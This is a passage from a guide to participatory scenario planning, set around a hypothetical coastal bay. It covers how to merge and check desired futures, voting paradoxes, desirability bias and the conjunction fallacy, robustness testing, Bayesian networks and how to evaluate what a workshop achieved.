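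To merge its results on two axes, the group at the bay might choose the number of visitors, from few to many, and control of the waterfront, from the town to outside investors. The four corners are then the possible scenarios. Probably nobody in the group wants many visitors and outside control together. An exploratory exercise might keep that corner as a warning, but a set of desired futures should leave it empty. Neither axis should run from good to bad, because an axis from clean to dirty water, for example, would give two corners that nobody wants.

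Scenarios can differ from one another without being real alternatives. *Future scenario building for a climate resilient society*, by Kotrikla, Fameli and colleagues, describes a workshop where 18 people on the Greek island of Chios built five scenarios for coping with climate change. Three of them focus on forests and water, farming, and tourism, and the island could pursue all three at once. The other two are closer to alternatives, because one relies on strong central policy and the other on a grassroots movement. Kotrikla and colleagues call the scenarios complementary and suggest that a hybrid of all five may work best, which means the scenarios are largely parts of one plan. A facilitator can check for this overlap by asking, for each pair of scenarios, whether the same place could carry out both in full.

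### A small morphological table

A morphological table has one row for each important choice and lists the possible answers across the row. A scenario consists of one answer from every row. For the bay, a very small table might look like this:

| Choice | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | Many, in summer | Fewer, all year | Hardly any |
| The empty flats | Stay second homes | House hotel staff | House fishing and farming families |
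| Money for the treatment plant | Charge per hotel night | Charge on second homes | National grant |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In the consistency check, the group looks for pairs of answers that cannot go together. With hardly any visitors, there are no hotel staff to house, and a charge per hotel night raises nothing. A charge on second homes also raises nothing if staff or families move into the flats, assuming the flats are the bay's only second homes. These four impossible pairs rule out ten combinations and leave 17.

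The check also revealed a weakness in one popular future. If the bay has hardly any visitors and fishing and farming families live in its flats, the only remaining way to pay for the plant is a national grant. The group can accept this risk or add another answer, such as higher water bills.

People should question the exclusions too, because the table describes an end state, and some answers that conflict at the end can follow one another. For example, the flats will not all fill up in the same year, so a charge on second homes could pay for the plant while many are still empty. If the group accepts this argument, two of the impossible pairs become possible and 22 combinations remain.

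The group picks a few of the remaining combinations that differ from one another in every row. One might combine summer crowds, second homes and a charge on those homes. Another might combine visitors all year, staff in the flats and a charge per night. A third might combine hardly any visitors, local families and a grant. All three pass the check, but the group still has to ask whether anyone wants them.

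A group that already has scenarios can work in reverse and enter each one in the table. Two scenarios with the same answers are probably duplicates, and if a scenario has no answer for a row, its writers have not decided that point. Stauffacher (2020), in *Scenario integration*, describes a one-day workshop that works in both directions. One group writes visions freely while another draws up the rows and answers. The second group then tries to express the visions in its table and notes the gaps, while the first looks for missing rows and checks whether its visions differ enough. Stauffacher advises inviting only stakeholders who are willing to work with abstract language, and collecting other people's views separately as stories. At the bay, the cleaner could describe her day and then fill in the table with a facilitator.

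The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each row added to the table. With three answers per row, the Chios group's ten rows would give 59,049 combinations, and the 37 rows in MED 2050 would give about 450 quadrillion. Plan Bleu, the French centre that ran MED 2050 within a United Nations programme for the Mediterranean, considers it very difficult to combine more than about ten rows at once.

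Amine, Lacroix and Theys (2025), in *The Mediterranean by 2050*, describe two ways around this. About twenty people, including members of the project's steering committee and its foresight group, worked in two groups for a day and a half. One group sorted the 37 rows into seven components, such as governance, population and the economy. It built small scenarios for each component, then combined them into full scenarios. It changed moderators for each scenario so that no one person would influence them all. This group produced five outlines.

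The other group first asked which rows mattered most. It separated developments that will continue in almost any future, such as climate change and population trends, from those that are uncertain, such as cooperation between countries. The first kind had to appear in every scenario, so only the second could distinguish one scenario from another. The group then agreed on six scenario ideas and worked backwards to find answers for all 37 rows, which took a great deal of time. Even with the smallest table, an organiser can separate developments in this way and leave out rows for those that belong in every scenario, such as hotter summers in the bay.

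In a plenary session, the two groups put their eleven outlines in one table and merged similar ones until six remained. Four of the six had nearly the same titles and list positions as outlines from the second group. Only the word "pragmatism" clearly came from the first group's titles, and that group's "responsible, learning society" is no longer a separate scenario. Titles are weak evidence of whose ideas were kept, since a merged text can include ideas from both groups. But when one group brings a more complete set, the other group's ideas may end up as details in it. Reading out the smaller set first would give those ideas a better chance.

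### Negotiating in pairs

*Creating a Shared Vision*, a landscape planning workbook by Bevk, Pipan and colleagues based on four cases in Slovenia and Switzerland, has groups negotiate in pairs. First, each group presents its plan, and the others rate how it would affect their own, from very negative to very positive. The facilitator uses these ratings to pair the groups. Each pair then works out a joint plan, and both groups must take at least one step towards the other.

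Pairing similar groups first leaves the hardest conflicts for the last round. Pairing opposed groups first spreads the conflicts over the rounds, and Bevk and colleagues think it may lead to more innovative solutions. Their procedure continues until a single plan remains, so organizers who want alternatives should pair similar groups and stop early. With six scenarios, one round leaves three that still differ. If opposed groups were paired first, all three might be compromises between building and protection, which would give a council little to choose between.

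The workbook's simplest option is a discussion with everyone, in which an illustrator draws the agreed plan on a map and leaves out anything without consensus. This suits small groups with few disagreements. In other groups, it can easily remove whatever made the plans different. Bevk and colleagues warn that workshops seeking consensus often produce general goals that everyone had already accepted, and that the conflicts come back later and delay planning.

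### When majorities contradict themselves

A scenario built from the most popular items may combine items that few people want together. Suppose three people are discussing the port and the wetland beside it. The first wants the port to grow and the wetland protected, and thinks the two are compatible. The second wants only the port to grow, and the third wants only the wetland protected. Two of the three support each item, but only the first person supports a scenario with both.

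| | Port growth | Wetland protection | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. Two out of three support the port, two out of three support the wetland, and two out of three reject the combination. A facilitator who combines the popular items will produce the scenario with both, which most of the group will vote against.

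Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's answers can avoid such contradictions in every case if it treats all people alike, treats all questions alike and always gives a complete set of answers. A group can avoid the contradictions by treating some questions differently, for example by having people choose between whole scenarios and letting the parts follow from that choice. Here, the port alone, the wetland alone and the combination would each have one supporter, and a workshop meant to produce alternatives can keep all three.

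With more items, the result may have no supporters. A group might vote on winter conferences, a bigger fishing fleet and a harbour without cars. The hotel owner opposes the fleet because of the smell, the fisherman opposes the car ban because he needs his van, and a retired resident opposes the conferences. Each wants the other two items, so all three pass by two votes to one, and everyone has voted against part of the resulting scenario. They might still accept it as a compromise if the parts they dislike matter little to them. The facilitator has to ask, because the votes on single items don't show this.

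In one of Bevk and colleagues' evaluation methods, participants put green stickers on the parts of a plan they support and red ones on those they oppose, and the parts with the most green stickers get priority in the final plan. The stickers are quick to use and show where people disagree, but they don't show whether two popular parts can coexist, so the group should discuss the assembled plan as a whole before adopting it.

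Votes between whole scenarios can also go wrong. Suppose the hotel owner ranks conferences first, then fishing, then a nature reserve. The fisherman ranks fishing first, then the reserve, then conferences. The retired resident ranks the reserve first, then conferences, then fishing. By two votes to one, conferences beat fishing, fishing beats the reserve, and the reserve beats conferences. If the facilitator puts two scenarios to the vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result.

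Bevk and colleagues treat voting as a last resort and recommend publishing the votes with the outcome. For a set of alternatives, it is more useful to ask everyone which scenarios they could live with and record the number of people for each.

### Straw men, orphans and staff authors

Organisers who already prefer one future may add straw men, scenarios included only to make the favourite look good. The favourite usually has a pleasant title, named people and solved problems, while the others are short and end badly. MED 2050 partly avoided this by giving all six scenarios the same four sections, including an assessment of plausibility. But no supporter of growth would choose the title of one scenario, "Growth at all costs in a fragmented Mediterranean". This is because MED 2050 presents three futures of decline as warnings, which don't need to attract supporters, alongside three paths to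 sustainable development.

Every scenario in a set of desired futures needs people who want it. They should write its title and its best case, and its opponents can add the drawbacks afterwards. The organisers can then remove the titles and ask an outsider which scenario the writers preferred. If the outsider can tell at once, the set needs more work.

A scenario can also end up with no supporters because it came from the leftover quadrant of a two-axis grid, a consistent row of answers in a table, or a compromise that satisfied nobody. Each final scenario should have at least two or three people willing to present it as a future they want. If nobody volunteers, the group can drop the scenario or find out which part people dislike. The group should be more careful about dropping a scenario with one committed supporter, especially if that person is the only one from their stakeholder group.

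It is harder to notice when staff write the scenarios, because the texts often improve. In MED 2050, the workshop produced a few outlines, and the steering committee then settled the titles and wrote the nearly seventy pages, so the committee must have supplied most of the detail. Plan Bleu also drew on interviews and the visions of a youth commission, and presented the drafts to many audiences, but Amine and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly achieved the participation they had hoped for.

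Some views are lost before the merging, when people fill in the cards. In a EUMEPLAT workshop, one participant worried that the EU could come to oversee the control of information across its member states. According to Carpentier and Miconi, critical views of Europe like this one came up in some discussions, but people rarely wrote them on the cards. Merging only the cards would therefore make the participants seem to trust the EU more than they did.

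Stauffacher recommends deciding by the end of the workshop who will finalise the scenarios. On Chios, experts commented on the drafts, and the local core group then decided on the changes. Whoever writes the final versions can number the original scenarios, list the source numbers under each final scenario, and print staff additions in a different colour. Participants then need a week or two to raise objections with someone who has the authority to change the text.

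## Testing desired futures against forecasts and outside conditions

After the merge, the group at the bay has three or four futures that people want, with steps towards each. It still doesn't know how likely any of them is, or how they would fare if conditions outside the bay changed. One scenario houses hotel staff in the empty flats and pays for the heating with a charge on second homes. Parliament may refuse the charge, builders may leave for the capital, or summers may become too hot for tourists. The group controls none of this. It is also poorly placed to judge these risks, because its members want the scenario to work and have just spent a day making it vivid.

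### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures cannot show that wishes cause expectations. People may favour a candidate because they think he will win, or the same news may shape both their preference and their expectation. The paper therefore reviews experiments in which researchers influenced which outcome people wanted, mostly by offering a reward if a particular card came up.

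People making yes-or-no predictions were clearly more likely to predict a card when they wanted it. Across 12 samples, wanting the card multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half the players predicted an unwelcome card, for example, about 69% would predict a welcome one. But when people judged how likely the card was, wanting it had almost no effect on average (0.01 standard deviations). In five samples that used more natural events than card games, the average effect was small (0.20 standard deviations).

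In later experiments, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues asked students to predict outcomes such as the winners of toy car races (*The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*). The students' wishes influenced their predictions more when the evidence for the two outcomes was about equally strong. Planning groups face many questions where the evidence is similarly balanced, such as whether parliament will agree to a charge by 2033.

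*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) examined six Delphi studies, a setting closer to a workshop. Participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. Later rounds reduced the difference but did not always remove it. The wishes were not randomly assigned, so some participants may have liked a development because they already knew it was coming. The same bias could still affect the group at the bay, since everyone who wrote a scenario wants it, and averaging their estimates would not remove the effect of a wish they share.

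This evidence suggests that the facilitator should ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and put the question to people who prefer a different scenario. The warning applies only to events that the group can't influence. Krizan and Windschitl left out outcomes that people could control, because a runner who wants to win will train harder and may rightly expect to do better. The hotel association can reasonably think winter leases more likely because it wants them, but its wishes are not evidence of how parliament will vote.

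### Why a fuller story seems more likely

Adding details to a scenario makes it more convincing but cannot make it more probable, because two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and explain that people break it when the fuller description better matches their idea of how things happen.

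*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, describes a test of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events could not happen unless the break in relations did.

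The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of analysts of a cause that the first had overlooked. A good scenario can help people in the same way. Someone who reads about winter leases for the first time may reasonably decide that a lively winter is more likely than they had thought. But it would be a mistake to think that the whole story, with its leases, loans and new law, is more likely than a lively winter, however it comes about. Tversky and Kahneman also found people making this kind of mistake when they judged both statements, so overlooked causes cannot explain every case.

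The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The facilitator could ask, "Out of 100 towns like ours, how many would have the charge by 2033?" and then, "How many of those would also have enough builders?"

Suppose the flats scenario depends on five outside conditions, each with a probability of 0.8, and that they are independent of one another.

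| Outside condition | Probability | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament allows the charge in time | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Enough builders stay in the area | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Winter visitors keep coming | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Summers stay cool enough for the hotels to survive | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Hotel staff can still afford the rents | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Each condition looks fairly safe, but if the five are independent, they all hold only about one time in three. They are probably not independent. If the same recession would break all five and nothing else would break any of them, the chance that all five hold is 0.8. If success in one makes another harder, as when a building boom brings visitors but raises rents, the chance can be below 0.33. In the second question, the facilitator allows for this dependence by asking about builders only in towns that already have the charge.

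A result of 0.33 is no reason to drop the scenario, because it applies only to the scenario exactly as written. The town might still fill half the flats by another route. The calculation is more useful for showing where a fallback would help. If a national grant had an even chance of replacing a refused charge, the first condition would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and the total to 0.37. With an equally good fallback for every condition, the total would be 0.59. These gains are a good reason to keep the reserve list of actions from the earlier stages.

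### Four checks, in order

The group should first check each scenario for internal consistency, since a scenario that contradicts itself will fail under any outside conditions. The group can do most of this checking with a morphological table.

The second check tests the desired future against outside conditions. Someone writes two or three short accounts of how the world might change, such as a long recession, very hot summers or a government that cuts grants to towns. For each account, the group asks which actions would still work and whether people would still want the result. An action that works under all of them is called robust. For example, a register of empty flats is useful in a boom or a recession, but a loan fund for heating might not survive a recession.

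The third check compares resources with known budgets. Suppose the town charges 1,000 second homes €200 each a year, which raises €200,000. It wants to lend landlords €20,000 per flat to heat 15 flats a year, which costs €300,000. Landlords repay a tenth of the loan each year, and a flat stops paying the charge once staff live in it. The fund falls short by €100,000 in the first year, but repayments close the gap by the fifth, after a total shortfall of about €240,000. The town can afford the plan if it saves the charge for three years beforehand, because the €600,000 raised would cover the shortfall.

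But if another scenario group has promised half of the charge to the treatment plant, the savings are only €300,000. The first year uses €200,000 of that and the second needs about €170,000, so the fund runs out in its second year. Someone from the council's finance office should therefore do this check with all the plans on one sheet.

The last check prepares the group for the possibility that the path to the desired future will fail. Kok, van Vliet and colleagues mention "signposts" in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (2011). These are factors that people can monitor to see which scenario the world is moving towards. For a desired future, the most useful signposts give early warning of failure.

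| Sign | When to look | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The coastal towns have not sent parliament a joint request | End of 2029 | Apply for a national grant |
| Builders have finished fewer than ten flats in a year | Every year from 2036 | Train apprentices, or move the target date |
| Winter rents have risen faster than hotel wages for two years | Every year from 2036 | Write a rent limit into new loans |

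Each sign needs a date, a threshold and a person who will check it. The group should agree on all three before the work starts, because people who have spent years on a plan can usually find a reason to wait another year.

### European water under four sets of conditions

Kok and colleagues report an unusually complete attempt at the second check in SCENES, a project on the future of Europe's fresh water up to 2050. A panel of about 35 people from companies, government, science and NGOs met for four workshops between September 2007 and January 2010. Only 12 to 15 of them came to each of the three scenario workshops, and five came to all three. Project experts made up the other half of the participants.

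The panel first wrote exploratory scenarios. To save time, it started with four from a United Nations environmental assessment and rewrote them so thoroughly that even the titles changed. In "Economy First", markets open up, innovation spreads and inequality causes unrest. In "Policy Rules", European policies become steadily less effective until severe climate impacts lead the public to support them. In "Fortress Europe", crises and terrorism lead Europe to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency. In "Sustainability Eventually", strict top-down measures slowly give way to local networks and changed habits.

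At the last workshop, a three-day event, four groups worked backwards from a desired end-point of sustainable water management, supply and use. Each group had to treat one exploratory scenario as a fixed context. The groups listed the obstacles and opportunities in that context, set milestones, and proposed actions to reach them. All four adjusted the end-point to fit their context. In the Fortress Europe scenario, for example, sustainable water came second to people's security.

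| Context | Obstacles | Opportunities | Milestones and actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy First | 15 | 8 | 41 | 64 |
| Sustainability Eventually | 5 | 3 | 58 | 66 |
| Fortress Europe | 18 | 11 | 43 | 72 |
| Policy Rules | 6 | 5 | 30 | 41 |
| All four | 44 | 27 | 172 | 243 |

(The published count of milestones for Fortress Europe is ten higher, but it doesn't fit the published totals.)

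All four groups named lack of money as an obstacle, and none seemed to have enough to reach the end-point. They also all listed the impacts of climate change as an opportunity, because floods and droughts could push governments to act.

The project then looked for elements that held in all four contexts. Each group judged how well its strategies would work in the other three, the whole panel made a list in a final session, and the researchers compared the backcasts afterwards. These three methods together produced 15 "robust elements". Four are not really actions: lack of money, weak governance, climate impacts, and the failure of the EU's main water law. The other eleven are changes to institutions, economic instruments such as water pricing, land-use planning and farming, reform of farm subsidies, awareness-raising, public–private partnerships, water saving, pilot experiments, flood prevention,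 energy, and investment in technology. Only awareness-raising came out of all three methods.

Kok and colleagues concede that no element seems fully robust, since the timing, the responsible body or the source of money differed between contexts. Technology appeared in every backcast but meant very different things. An idea can also recur because the same people in the same building thought of it four times, rather than because it would work everywhere. Awareness-raising is also vague and hard to object to, so it passes this kind of test more easily. A stricter test would require each group to explain how an action could fail in its context, and would keep only the actions for which nobody found a convincing explanation.

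The groups' backcasts did not always match the exploratory stories they were set in. The Economy First backcast relied on awareness campaigns that were missing from its story, and was more hopeful overall. The Sustainability Eventually backcast left out a split between wet and dry countries. These changes look like wishful thinking, though the groups were more pessimistic about the water law than the original stories were. Kok and colleagues think they would have needed another workshop to resolve the contradictions.

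Of the 13 stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire, 85% were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios but only 54% with the robust strategies, which some found too general. The groups had said precisely when things should happen, but were much less precise about who would do them and how. One participant found it confusing to start from a desired end-point inside an exploratory scenario. Three days seem to have been too few, and a town that tries this would probably do better with two contexts instead of four.

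### Which to write first

SCENES wrote the outside conditions first and the desired end-point last, whereas Borri and Camarda's stages begin with what people want. Schneider and Rist's 2014 study of water in the Crans-Montana-Sierre region of the Swiss Alps combined both kinds of scenario, normative and exploratory, with stakeholder participation. The order matters. In a mountain resort, for example, people who start with their wishes may ask for green pastures, artificial snow and full reservoirs, and learn only later that there isn't enough water for all three in a dry decade. If they start with the dry decade instead, they may never say that they want green pastures.

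If participants write the exploratory scenarios first, they describe the outside world before they have a plan to defend, though they still have preferences. *Advancing a Responsible Future Quantum Internet* (Van der Enden, Profitiliotis and Croese, 2025) describes Dutch workshops on a future network for quantum computers. Participants explored four extreme scenarios for 2050, and the researchers then drew 18 desired outcomes from the discussions. The researchers acknowledge that all the participants worked in or around quantum technology and probably favoured its success. The desired future did badly on preventing malicious use, perhaps because people in the field are reluctant to discuss it.

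This order also lets the organisers' choice of scenarios shape what people want. If the four scenarios differ in trade and security, the desired future will probably be about trade and security. Kok and colleagues add that a long exploratory process may not be worthwhile when the desired change is very large. The contexts that seemed most useful to them differed from the present in some important respects but not all.

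For a workshop about a place, I would have the group start with the desired future while other people describe the outside conditions. Two council officers and a climate researcher could write three short accounts of those conditions and keep them from the group until it has finished its scenarios. That way the forecasts can't influence the visions, and the group can't choose easy conditions for its own test.

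### Making causal claims checkable

All these tests depend on claims about causes, which are easy to miss in a story. PEGASO, an EU project on managing the coasts of the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, tried to make them explicit. *Scenarios Tools for ICZM* (Potschin, Haines-Young and colleagues, 2014) describes a workshop the project held in Rabat in 2013, unrelated to the one Borri and Camarda ran there in 2002. PEGASO took its desired future from principles that coastal planners had already agreed on, and asked what would help or prevent two of its goals, balanced urban development and the preservation of nature.

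Seven groups drew influence diagrams, with cards for factors and arrows from causes to effects. The organisers limited the number of cards and arrows, so the groups had to decide which causes mattered most. Each group then imagined a best and a worst case and sorted the factors by whether people could control them. In a questionnaire that 49 people answered, governance and the tourist sector seemed controllable even in the worst case, while food and energy security, political uncertainty and adaptation to climate change seemed so only in the best case. Potschin and colleagues suggest starting with what people can control in either case, which is another way of looking for robust actions.

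A Bayesian network adds probabilities to such a diagram. Each factor has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes. For the bay, the probability of clean water in August might depend on the storage tank and the crowds.

| | Ordinary August | Crowded August |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tank | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| With the tank | 0.9 | 0.6 |

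If half of all Augusts are crowded, the tank raises the probability of clean water from 0.25 to 0.75. If every August becomes crowded, the tank raises it from 0.1 to 0.6, so the tank is still worth having but can't guarantee shellfish. Anyone can challenge a particular number, whereas a claim such as "investment in infrastructure will restore the bay" gives critics much less to check. For example, if the records show clean water in six of the last ten crowded Augusts, the 0.1 is probably too low.

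In Rabat, the groups had no time to turn their own diagrams into networks. A small team had built one beforehand, and the organisers used the questionnaire answers overnight to set how strongly some factors influenced the two goals. The next day, participants tried out their best and worst cases on it. One group found it clear and useful, while another thought it too simple and unrealistic. A third said that management efforts should have had a larger effect. They may have found a mistake in the network, or they may have overestimated what managers can do. Finding out which would have required testing the network's plausibility, and there was no time to do that.

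A network built from opinions can only show what those opinions imply. More than 70% of the participants in Rabat considered themselves researchers and about 10% were coastal managers or policy advisers, so the network mainly reflected what researchers believed. PEGASO later built another network, on the risk to coastal water quality, using data on land use, population, nutrients from rivers and sea temperature. Among the project's study areas, the northern Adriatic had the highest estimated risk and the Moroccan coast had one of the lowest. Potschin and colleagues call these results preliminary, but people can compare them with water samples.

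### When to ask for probabilities

Many facilitators would object that these calculations defeat the purpose of visioning. Asking "how likely is that?" during the fantasy phase could silence people just as the forbidden remarks about cost and law would. A low estimate from an official may also reduce a vision's chances, because people who expect it to fail are less likely to work for it.

The objection is right about the early stages, for a psychological reason as well. Van der Enden and colleagues note that people tend to consider a future unlikely if they find it hard to imagine. Before the fantasy phase, nobody has imagined the bay in any detail, so an early estimate would mostly measure how unfamiliar the idea is. After the fantasy phase, the group may overestimate the likelihood, because a vivid story seems more likely than it is. The group shouldn't trust its estimate for a whole scenario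 at either time.

Probabilities for separate facts do much less harm. During the critique phase, an engineer can say how often the treatment plant overflows without discouraging anyone's vision. In the obstacles stage, officials can estimate how long a new law takes. Estimates for the outside conditions should come after the scenarios are complete and each has people willing to present it, but before the council commits any money. The group can then respond to a low probability by finding a fallback or choosing a signpost, while still ranking the scenarios by what people want.

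## Judging whether the workshop achieved anything

Suppose that five years after the workshop on the bay, hotel staff live in forty of the flats that used to stand empty. The workshop may have given the hotels the idea, or the hotels might have rented the flats anyway because a new tax made them expensive to leave empty. In another town, every flat might still be empty even though the hotel owner and the cleaner learned a great deal from each other.

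A workshop can claim four results, and it can achieve any of them without the others.

| Claimed result | Evidence that would count | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned | They answer the same questions better than before, and still do months later | They say at the end of the day that they learned a lot |
| Relations between them improved | People who had no contact now call each other or work together | A friendly atmosphere in the room |
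| Someone used the scenarios in a decision | A dated plan, budget or vote contains an idea that earlier drafts lacked | Officials received the report |
| Conditions changed | The bay improves more than similar bays without a workshop | The bay improves |

Goodspeed (2017), in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning*, similarly distinguishes psychological, institutional and system outcomes, which an evaluator can look for in individuals, organisations and places.

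Learning is easiest to test with questions that have a correct answer. Before the workshop, the organisers could ask participants where the August sewage comes from and why the hotel owner wants more beds. The second question tests whether participants understand one another, and the hotel owner can check the answers.

Scenarios can influence a decision even when no text is copied from them. Barbanente and Khakee suggest that they can widen the criteria planners use to judge a policy. If the council starts asking, for every building permit, how many of the new homes will be occupied in January, it is using the scenarios even if it never mentions them.

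### What reviews of finished projects found

*Participatory scenario-planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) provides the most detailed count. It compares 23 projects carried out in 17 countries between 2003 and 2014. Many of the projects explored possible futures, but participants worked backwards from a desired future in only seven. The researchers who ran the projects answered 75 questions about them. Oteros-Rozas and co-authors found the projects through colleagues and do not claim that they are representative.

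All 23 projects produced reports, and 21 produced journal articles or books. Eleven monitored their effects, but only three of those continued monitoring after the project ended. The same team led all three.

The evidence was thin for each of the four results. Researchers named learning as a strength of 13 projects, but measuring it was a reason for the evaluation in only six. They reported new partnerships in 11 projects. In nine projects, people used the scenarios to discuss or guide ways of adapting to change, which is a weaker result than a decision. Only two projects had strong evidence of any long-term effects.

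Seven projects had strong evidence of short-term or long-term effects, and researchers had formally evaluated five of them. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues infer that the other projects might have found more effects if they had looked properly. That is possible, but their figures hardly support it. They count 15 formally evaluated projects in one place but write elsewhere that 20 had no formal evaluation, perhaps meaning an evaluation of outcomes. If 15 is right, five of the 15 evaluated projects (33%) had strong evidence, compared with two of the other eight (25%), and that difference is not significant in so small a sample.

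Later reviews describe much the same gap. Kuiper, Carpenter-Urquhart and colleagues (2024) present a database of 100 scenario studies from around the world in *Biosphere Futures*. They find much published work describing what a project produced, but little systematic comparison of methods. Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues (2026) review 46 papers in *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can support sustainable land management* and still call the method's effectiveness "underexplored".

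In a doctoral thesis, Poskitt finds the literature imprecise about what participants gain. Poskitt also cites an older criticism of participation, that the outcomes typically reflect the interests of whoever started the process. An evaluation can have the same bias. A research team may count an article as a success, while the fisherman who gave up three days of work to take part sees no benefit from it.

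Hamann and colleagues, who run such workshops, call it "notoriously challenging" to connect the workshops to concrete improvements, partly because many outcomes are intangible and take years to appear. They add that the process usually matters more than the scenarios. That may well be true, but then organisers should measure learning and relationships more carefully, since these are the results they claim.

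### Before and after, with and without

A before-and-after study asks participants the same questions at least twice. A Canadian project led by Elson Galang asks them before the workshops, just after them and three months later. Bennett Lab's *Social outcomes of participatory scenario planning for Canadian social-ecological landscapes* describes workshops on tidal wetlands in Nova Scotia; wetlands, farmland and urban green space in Quebec; and Indigenous governance of otters on the Pacific coast. The questionnaires measure systems thinking (how well people see that parts of a landscape affect one another), trust, environmental goals and empathy. Interviews and transcripts supplement the scores.

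This is a much better design than a questionnaire handed out as people leave, because it records where they started and whether a change lasts. But it covers only the first two results. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the workshop, such as news of a flood or having answered the same questionnaire before.

Many organisers already have the material for a simple evaluation. *Experiences from transdisciplinary workshops* (Darnhofer and Loibl, 2007) describes four one-day workshops for farming people in the Austrian town of Gars am Kamp. Men and women met separately, each group for two days a fortnight apart. Farmers and scientists were meant to learn from each other about climate change and an ageing population, and Darnhofer and Loibl judged the process mainly by their own reflections.

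On the first day, the participants wrote on flipcharts which global forces would affect local farming most and what they needed to learn quickly to survive as a farm. The organisers could have asked both questions again at the end of the second day and compared the answers. On another flipchart, the organisers asked which goals people would get personally involved in. They could have phoned the participants a year later to find out how many had done so.

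A comparison group helps separate the workshop's effects from those of outside causes. Suppose forty people apply for twenty places in the bay workshop. The organisers draw lots, and the twenty who miss out attend a second workshop three months later. Just before the second workshop, all forty again rate their trust in the other stakeholder groups from 1 to 5.

| | Before | Three months later | Change |
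|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| Still waiting | 2.8 | 3.1 | +0.3 |

In a before-and-after study, the workshop would appear to have raised scores by 0.6 points. But scores also rose by 0.3 points among people who stayed at home, so the best estimate of the effect is 0.3. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.5 either way, and the true effect could be zero. Combining results from four workshops of this size that asked the same questions would halve the margin, making an effect of 0.3 just distinguishable from zero. Organisers therefore have a good reason to share a questionnaire instead of each writing a new one.

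Choosing participants by lot is not always practical. A workshop on sewage needs the water company's engineer, so the organisers should invite people like her directly and leave them out of the comparison. In a small town, the people who attended will also talk to those still waiting to attend, which makes the measured effect too small.

In a controlled experiment on business scenario planning in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that it improved the quality of management students' decisions and made them less sensitive to how a problem was worded. This is encouraging evidence about learning, but the experiment did not test whether scenario planning helps to reconcile neighbours or persuade a council.

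Missing answers can distort the results of any of these designs. Suppose twenty people attend, twelve reply three months later, and nine of those report that they learned something. The organisers can truthfully write "75% of respondents", but those nine are only 45% of the participants, and people who found the day useless are probably the least likely to reply.

### Going back after ten years

The last two results take longer to appear. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, studied three Dutch backcasting projects on protein foods that could replace meat, food in households, and combining several uses of rural land. Earlier evaluations of such projects had stopped after three years at most, whereas Quist examined what had followed seven to ten years after the projects ended.

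In a 2011 article with Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt, he reported substantial follow-up from the protein and land-use projects and very little from the one on households. All three used backcasting, so the method alone evidently doesn't determine how much follow-up a project gets. They attribute the follow-up partly to people who kept promoting a vision and to institutions that protected it.

A long interval also makes causes harder to establish. After ten years, people may remember the workshop as the start of something that was already under way. Quist relied partly on interviews, and he had worked on two of the three projects himself, which gave him access but also a stake in the findings. Dated documents are a useful check because they can show that an idea was already in a company's plans before the workshop.

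A workshop's effect is hardest to establish when the change it sought was in a whole country. The Mont Fleur scenarios, written in the early 1990s by people from across South African politics, described ways the country could go after apartheid. In one, called Icarus, a new government spent so freely that the currency fell. Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, question the project's long-term benefit because the country later slid to 105th of 156 in a world happiness ranking and did worse on perceived corruption, though elsewhere in the article they credit the project with deep impacts. The ranking can't show whether the scenarios helped, since nobody knows where South Africa would have stood without them. It would be more useful to find out whether finance officials cited Icarus when they set their first budgets.

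### How little the Mediterranean project measured

Critics of this kind of planning say that it gives well-argued issues priority over important ones. Borri and Camarda replied that the method would be less questionable if there was evidence that participants knew more afterwards. They therefore planned to track each person's ratings through the rounds and to ask participants to rate how much they had learned. In Rabat they did neither, because they lacked time and had technical problems.

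Participants' ratings of their own learning would have been weak evidence. People who enjoy a workshop tend to think they learned from it, and someone who discovers how complicated a free trade zone is may feel less knowledgeable than before. A record of how each person rated the concerns in every round would have been more useful, because it could show whose ratings changed and when.

The remaining evidence is Borri and Camarda's impression, from a quick look at a partial report, that participants shifted from financial to social and environmental criteria. This could have been tested by having two outsiders label each comment in the chat log as financial, social or environmental, without knowing which round it came from, and then comparing the rounds. Even a confirmed shift would show only that people used different criteria during the workshop, not that they made decisions differently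 once back at their offices.

There is even less evidence on the other results. Khakee's comparison of the three countries records no steps to share the visions more widely in Izmir or Tunis. *Understanding multiple aspects of present space with the help of future scenarios* (Khakee and Grassini, 2015) used the Izmir scenarios to interpret the city's present space 14 years after the workshop. This shows that the scenarios remained useful to researchers, but not that the city used them.

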